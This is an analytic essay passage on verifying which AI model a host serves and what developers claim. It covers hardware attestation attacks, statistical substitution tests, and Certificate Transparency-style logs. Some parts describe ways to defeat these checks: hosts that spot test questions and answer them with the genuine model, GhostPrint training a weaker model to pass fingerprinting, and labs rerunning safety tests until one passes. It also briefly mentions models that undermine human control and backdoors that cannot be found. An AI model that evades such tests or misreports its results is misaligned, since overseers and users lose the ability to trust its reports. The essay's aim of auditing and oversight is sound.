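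Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. This position is reasonable for a customer who fears only remote intruders, but it doesn't help the hospital if it distrusts the host, which owns the servers and can open them.

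De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further in *DDRop*, a later physical attack. They built a small device that discards data on its way to memory, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. The device takes minutes to install, and on Intel's system they used it to forge attestations. A host that can forge attestations can run any software and any model it likes.

Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read a customer's protected memory and forge attestations on AMD processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack with the same result. The attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the memory protections never start properly. The Hacker News' *New Mior and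 Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, which exposes data but does not let the attacker forge attestations as Mior does.

AMD treats software attacks differently from physical ones. The Hacker News reports that AMD listed fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August and planned further firmware for server makers in November and December. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated the flaw behind StackWarp, another attack on its protected machines, as low severity and had offered server patches since July 2025. Patches work only if the host installs them and the customer's software rejects servers without them, so Meta's check of the firmware version matters.

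An attacker may be able to read a user's data without breaking the chip. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues found that after a genuine server passes the check, an attacker can divert the connection so that the user's device encrypts its data for a different, compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), they tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

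These attacks show that a cloud server's attestation is less reliable when the attacker is the server's owner than when the attacker is a remote intruder. They targeted Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware or the connection protocol, so they don't show that Apple's servers are vulnerable.

### How many answers to check

Statistical tests need no cooperation from the host. The tester sends questions, collects the answers, and compares them with what the genuine model would write. Suppose the host sends a share *q* of requests, chosen at random, to a substitute, and the hospital can recognise every substituted answer. The chance that *m* checks catch the substitute at least once then has the same form as in Chrome's sampling of SCTs:

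1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

If 1% of requests go to the substitute, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it. If 10% do, 29 checks are enough. As a rule of thumb, the hospital needs about 3/*q* checks for a 95% chance, where *q* is the share of requests that go to the substitute.

No real test recognises every substituted answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, extend the formula to a test that recognises only a share *s* of them:

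1 − (1 − *qs*)^*m*.

If *q* is 1% and *s* is 20%, 300 checks have only a 45% chance of success, and the hospital needs about 1,500 checks for a 95% chance.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If 1% of the genuine model's answers look suspicious, a hospital that raises the alarm at the first suspicious answer will accuse an honest host in 95% of its 300-question tests. To keep that figure below 5%, no more than about one genuine answer in 6,000 can look suspicious. Practical tests therefore count the suspicious answers and raise an alarm only above a threshold. When the genuine and substitute models write so similarly that no single answer stands out, the number of questions needed grows with 1/*q*², where *q* is the share of answers that come from the substitute. Halving that share makes the test four times as long.

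### Telling a substitute from an honest difference

Honest hosts of the same model don't all give the same answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to their own copies of two models and to several hosts, with the models set to choose the most likely token at every step, which should remove the randomness. The outputs never matched exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts of the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, because the hosts had compressed the weights or ran different low-level software. A measurable difference by itself is therefore poor evidence of fraud.

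Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for such differences. The tester runs the claimed model on its own computer and uses it to score how surprising each returned answer is. For the token at position *t*, let *s*ₜ be its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Let *H*ₜ be the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² its variance. The score for the whole answer is

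*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

An answer from the claimed model should usually score near zero. A host's settings can shift all the scores together. This is particularly true of the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The tester therefore finds the temperature at which the scores best balance out, then counts as suspicious any answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for the number of suspicious answers, the tester generates answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings. In the main tests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 out of 200.

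Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary hosts of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They simulated dishonest hosts by mixing in real answers from other models. One test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers coming from a substitute model, the test caught the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On long answers, it caught one deployment of Qwen's previous release at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from that deployment. In 79% to 99% of tests, it also flagged one host that added its own instructions to the prompt, an openly documented practice.

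Compressed copies can be just as hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because the host can instruct it to give a false name.

### What the tests have found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. It identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers and examined three closely, testing eight models on each. Its main method, LLMmap, sends a set of chosen questions and matches the answers to a library of known models.

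Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 matched the wrong model. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But two of the 11 matched a larger model than the one sold (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A host that wants to save money has no obvious reason to substitute a larger model, so some mismatches may be errors of the method or have other causes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports a conclusion about the model but doesn't prove it.

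They set up three honest services and three dishonest ones to measure the error rates. They also tried Model Equality Testing, a test of whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. The table compares these results with those of API-TAIL and IRIS, a test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin that prompts models for random numbers and checks for each model's characteristic biases.

| Test | Queries | Share substituted | Honest hosts flagged | Substitution missed |
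|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 100 per service | All | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 600 per service | All | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| IRIS | 80 | 30% | 1.7% | 15% on average, leaving out the 54 of 272 pairs that are hardest to tell apart |
| API-TAIL | 200 | 10% | 6.9% at most | 31% or less in 13 of 16 settings, nearly all in the hardest |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the models and the share of answers substituted differ between them. A complete replacement is much easier to detect than a substitute that gives one answer in ten. Mei and colleagues tried their own version of Model Equality Testing on short answers with 10% substitution, and it detected none of the substitution when they allowed for the same range of honest settings as in API-TAIL.

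A service can also run the right model and still give worse answers. All three shadow services passed the LLMmap check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84% on Google's own service to about 37% on theirs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut how much the model reasons before answering. This would matter to the hospital as much as a substituted model, and even a perfect check of the weights would not detect it.

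### Hosts that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the host treats test questions like any others. Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares incoming questions with known benchmarks, sends the matches to the genuine model, and gives everyone else the substitute. If the host recognises a share *r* of the test questions, the chance of catching it with otherwise perfect checks falls to

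1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))^*m*.

With *q* at 1% and *m* at 300, a host that recognises 90% of the questions reduces the tester's chance from 95% to 26%. If the host recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many questions the tester sends.

Test questions should therefore look like ordinary ones. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use natural prompts for this reason. API-TAIL also works with ordinary prompts and needs only one answer to each. The hospital could in principle save its real questions and answers and score a random sample later, so the host would have no separate test traffic to recognise. But the hospital would need the computing power to run the claimed model and permission to use patients' data this way.

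A host can also disguise the substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, an attack that trains a weaker model to pass fingerprinting tests.

API-TAIL works only if the tester has the model's weights. For a closed model, a tester can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did. But if the developer quietly changes the model on its own service, the tester has nothing independent to compare it with. The tester can detect a change by comparing new answers with old ones, but can't tell from them whether the new model is the one the developer named.

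### Signing each answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the host sign every answer. The signature would cover the model's name, the time, a number the host never reuses, and hashes of the question, the answer, and the model's weights. The hospital's software would fetch the public key from the host's website and use it to check the signature.

The hospital could then detect whether anyone had altered the answer in transit, and the host couldn't later deny having given it. But the host holds the signing key and fills in the model's name and hash itself, so a dishonest host could run the cheap model, enter the expensive model's hash, and produce a valid signature. The signed answer wouldn't help anyone discover the substitution, though it would be good evidence of the lie if someone later proved that the models had been switched.

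The scheme would work better against resellers. If Example Lab ran the model and signed the answers, a shadow service couldn't pass off a cheaper model's answers as Example Lab's, as long as the hospital knew Example Lab's key and insisted on its signature. The hash of the question would also reveal whether the reseller had altered the hospital's prompt.

Catching a dishonest host would require measured software in protected hardware to control the signing key and sign only what the checked weights produced. Sharif's design allows the record that introduces the key to include a hardware attestation. The signature would then be as trustworthy as the hardware, which has the weaknesses described above. The proposal also uses P-256 signatures, which Chrome plans to reject for CAs, and leaves post-quantum signatures to a later revision.

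Sharif, the proposal's sole author, works for a company called CyberSecAI and submitted it to the IETF as an Internet-Draft in March 2026. The cover page gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is only Sharif's aim, since an individual can submit such a draft without the IETF's endorsement. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. Sharif wrote in it that no production system yet signed individual answers in a way that tied them to a model version and its training data.

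## Which conditions of Certificate Transparency hold for AI models

Public logs work for web certificates because five conditions hold. Each entry contains one precise claim, browsers reject unlogged certificates, a domain's owner can recognise a false certificate for it, browser vendors can punish the CA that signed that certificate, and everyone can read the same log.

The table shows who or what could fill each role for open-weight models, which anyone can download; hosted models, which people use through a company's service; and internal models, which only a laboratory's own staff and software use.

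| Condition | Web certificates | Open-weight models | Hosted models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A precise claim to log | This key belongs to this name | These files are this release | This model wrote this answer | None that outsiders see |
| A relying party that refuses unlogged items | Browsers | Loading software could, but generally doesn't | Phones, for the server software of Apple's and Meta's private services; few other customers can check | Only the laboratory itself |
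| A reader who can recognise a wrong entry | The name's owner | The developer, for signatures in its name; only insiders, for claims about training | The host; customers can sometimes detect a switch by testing | Staff and selected evaluators |
| A body able to punish | Browser vendors | Regulators; hosting sites can remove a model but can't recall copies | Regulators and large customers | Regulators and the company's board |
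| A single public view | Public logs, with some auditing for split views | Possible with a witnessed log | Possible for server software, though customers may still get different models | None |

### Claims, refusal and punishment

The hash of a model file is as precise as a certificate, but statements about a model's safety usually aren't. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good benchmark score may only mean that the model learned to do well on the benchmark. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing is premature. If a developer logged "we consider the risk low", nobody could use the log to prove it wrong, but a developer can log narrower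 statements, such as a score on a named test with stated settings.

It is also hard to tell which document counts as the developer's claim. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes model documentation as scattered across white papers, code repositories, model cards and blog posts. Developers often don't update these documents when the model changes, and many keep no proper record of versions.

Chrome could make CAs log certificates because it sits between websites and their visitors and can refuse unlogged certificates. Tools that load open-weight models are in a similar position, but they don't use it to require logging. When a laboratory uses a model only internally, it is the developer, host and user, so no outsider can refuse the model for being unlogged.

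Punishing a model developer is also harder than punishing a CA. A website whose CA is removed from the root store can buy a certificate from another CA. A hospital that has built its software around one model may find no close substitute, so a ban would harm people who did nothing wrong. If the model has open weights, anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it.

### What only the developer knows

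A bank can check a log entry against its own record of the certificates it ordered, and it has reason to, because a false certificate threatens its customers. Nobody outside Example Lab, the developer in the earlier examples, has a comparable record of the data it trained on, the tests it ran or the results it left out. Its employees know some of this, but they may have a duty of confidentiality, and exposing an error could harm the company.

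*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields overlap, lists as a misconception the idea that recording a model's provenance makes the model trustworthy. The survey discusses blockchains, but the argument applies equally to transparency logs. A developer who records that it used a certain dataset has only made a claim. Even if the claim is true, the dataset doesn't determine how the model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect it. Someone who knew all three still couldn't check the weights by repeating the training, since most training involves randomness and a second run gives different weights. People who have the weights also have no generally effective way to find a backdoor planted during training.

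The same problem arises with answers. Even proof that a particular model wrote an answer wouldn't show that the model deserves trust.

Better tools may weaken the point about repeating the work. After working out the missing settings, Liu and Tsai recreated most of the compressed models they tried, though compression is a far simpler computation than training. The point about backdoors would hold even if every training run were repeatable, because repeating the run would reproduce the backdoor.

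Allen and colleagues accept one use that resembles Certificate Transparency. A developer can publish the hashes of an open-weight model so that users can check that their files are authentic. Allen and colleagues consider it a limitation that a blockchain preserves false statements permanently, but this permanence is an advantage for anyone trying to hold a developer to what it said.

Suppose Example Lab logs a signed statement that it used no patient records, together with the hash of its training data. Two years later, a court orders it to hand over the data. The files match the logged hash, and they contain patient records. Because of the log, Example Lab can't deny making the statement or claim that these are different files from the ones it hashed, as it could otherwise try to do.

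So a fixed record can prove a contradiction only when combined with other evidence. The bank has that evidence in its own files. In Example Lab's case, the evidence is inside the lab, and a court, an employee or an inspector has to reveal it.

### A release-day record

Suppose Example Lab releases a model on 1 March and logs a signed entry with hashes of the model's files (*B*), its evaluation report (*R*) and its safety policy (*P*). Independent witnesses countersign the log's tree head that day, so the log operator isn't the only source for the date.

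*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar bundle of documents and checksums, with automatic checks that the reported hashes match the released files. Such checks catch a developer who changes a script and forgets to update the documentation, but not one who writes a false report.

In June the model gives dangerous medical advice, and Example Lab produces a report dated February that warns of this. The report's hash is not *R*, so it isn't the one that the lab logged at release. Example Lab could say that it wrote two reports in February and logged only one, and the log can't disprove this because it only shows that the logged report existed by a certain date. The lab could rule out this explanation in advance by stating in the log entry that the report with hash *R* covers every evaluation it relied on for the release.

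The record also lets the hospital detect a silent replacement. If Example Lab swaps the model's files under the same name, the hospital's next download won't match *B*. If the lab also logs the new files, anyone can see that there were two releases and when each was logged. For a hosted model, the hospital would need evidence from trusted hardware to connect the model's answers with *B*.

Changes to the policy are only partly provable. Suppose a lab promised in its policy to halt training if a model failed a certain test, then removed the promise from its website. The new text doesn't match *P*, so the policy has changed, but someone must have kept a copy of the old text to show what the lab had promised. Some commercial archives keep such copies. ConductAtlas' *GPT-4o System Card (PDF)* (2026) lists a stored snapshot of an OpenAI document with its SHA-256 hash and capture time. A customer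 has to trust the archive about the capture time unless an independent copy or a public log confirms it.

The record doesn't settle a dispute about an omitted test. If Example Lab ran 40 tests and left two failures out of the report, the report still matches *R*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions for developers about how they deal with unreported tests and whether they tested earlier versions of the model. It also suggests publishing the hash of a confidential preregistration, a plan written before the tests. If Example Lab had logged the hash of such a plan in January and later disclosed the plan, readers could compare the 40 planned tests with the 38 in the report.

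But the lab could try the tests privately before writing the plan, or repeat one until it gets the result it wants. If a model fails a safety test in 80% of runs, the chance that it passes at least once in ten runs is

1 − 0.8¹⁰,

or about 89%. A report of that single pass would be accurate and badly misleading. The lab could also log the hashes of several conflicting reports and later reveal only the one that events had favoured. Readers can guard against this by counting the lab's entries and asking to see the document behind each one.

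The record also doesn't help with a model that Example Lab never logs. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, but a model works equally well whether or not it is logged. If the lab keeps a stronger model for its own use and doesn't log it, readers of the log can't tell that an entry is missing.

### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A developer can log a confidential document without revealing it. It picks a random 256-bit number *r*, joins it to the document *D*, and logs

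*C* = SHA-256(*r* || *D*).

The developer later publishes *r* and *D*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. It can't substitute another document unless it finds a hash collision. Until then, the unknown random number *r* in front of the document prevents anyone from guessing *D* by hashing every possible version. Without *r*, a laptop could do this in seconds for a standard form with 20 pass-or-fail results, which has only 2²⁰ (about a million) possible versions.

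The developer could also hash each section of the report together with a new random number and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. It could then publish one section with an inclusion proof and withhold the rest. Readers who know how many sections the tree has can see how many are missing, and an inspector who receives the full report can confirm that it is the one the developer logged.

The hash doesn't require anyone to publish the report, and it doesn't help a hospital that must choose a model before the report is published.

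Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version, shows what a hash would miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

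In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Logged hashes would have fixed the wording of both versions, but the public learned of the difference between them because METR had read both.

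### Inspectors with inside access

An inspector inside the company can partly take the place of the domain owner by comparing what the company publishes with its internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

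Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

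Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

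OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, beginning in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Transluce's staff may study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused.

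Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Outsiders know least about these models, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before a release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It could strengthen that safeguard by logging the hash of the full report before OpenAI reviews it, so that a later inquiry could confirm that the committee's copy was complete. Its published terms don't include this step.

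Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer visit, by six people for four months, to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. According to further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

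Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower scope might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

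None of these inspectors has a browser vendor's power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Gyges cites METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. All four of OpenAI's assessors also lack authority that the company can't take back. They resemble monitors, which can find and report a problem but need someone else to act.

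### What the law requires

Regulators could act, and some laws now make developers publish or report information about their models, but none of the main laws in the EU, California or New York requires a public tamper-evident record.

The EU's AI Act provides for a largely public database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The database lists systems built for particular uses rather than the models inside them. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and most must keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and this list is the closest thing to a public model registry.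 But the Act doesn't require hashes of the models or a log that would expose a later change to the list.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites, and a report when they release a new frontier model. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. Because the developer keeps that text, a logged hash would help the state confirm later that the text was the original. The Act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a log would preserve evidence of what a developer had said.

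California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments aligned it closely with California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and file ownership statements with a new state office, which will create a register of companies rather than models.

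### Proposals for registries

In 2023 Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. Developers would file details of their models in confidence, so the government could see which models exist, including some that the public can't examine. The public would have to trust the agency running the registry to keep the records intact. The agency could reduce the need for trust by putting a hash of each filing, combined with a random number, in a public log. The random number would stop outsiders from using the hash to check guesses about what the filing says.

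Jeremy Howard, a developer of open-source AI software, argued the same year that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in a few hands. A log that accepts every entry avoids most of this danger. But it returns once software refuses unlogged models, because whoever decides which logs to accept can shut out developers, as browser vendors can shut out CAs.

A compulsory registry would also burden the many people who publish fine-tuned or compressed models. A model host could spare them this work by logging the hash of every upload itself, as Go's checksum database does for modules. The hospital could then check that it had received the same files as everyone else, even if the developer had signed nothing.

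Some proposals would also have developers publicly commit to their training data, training methods, intermediate versions and safety filters. Allen and colleagues object that storing and processing this is expensive for large models. Existing systems mostly keep the data elsewhere, often where users can't access it. Allen and colleagues also ask what people would do with the information. If the aim is to let people complain that a developer trained on their data without permission, someone must establish who owns the data and then find a way to remove its influence from the finished model.
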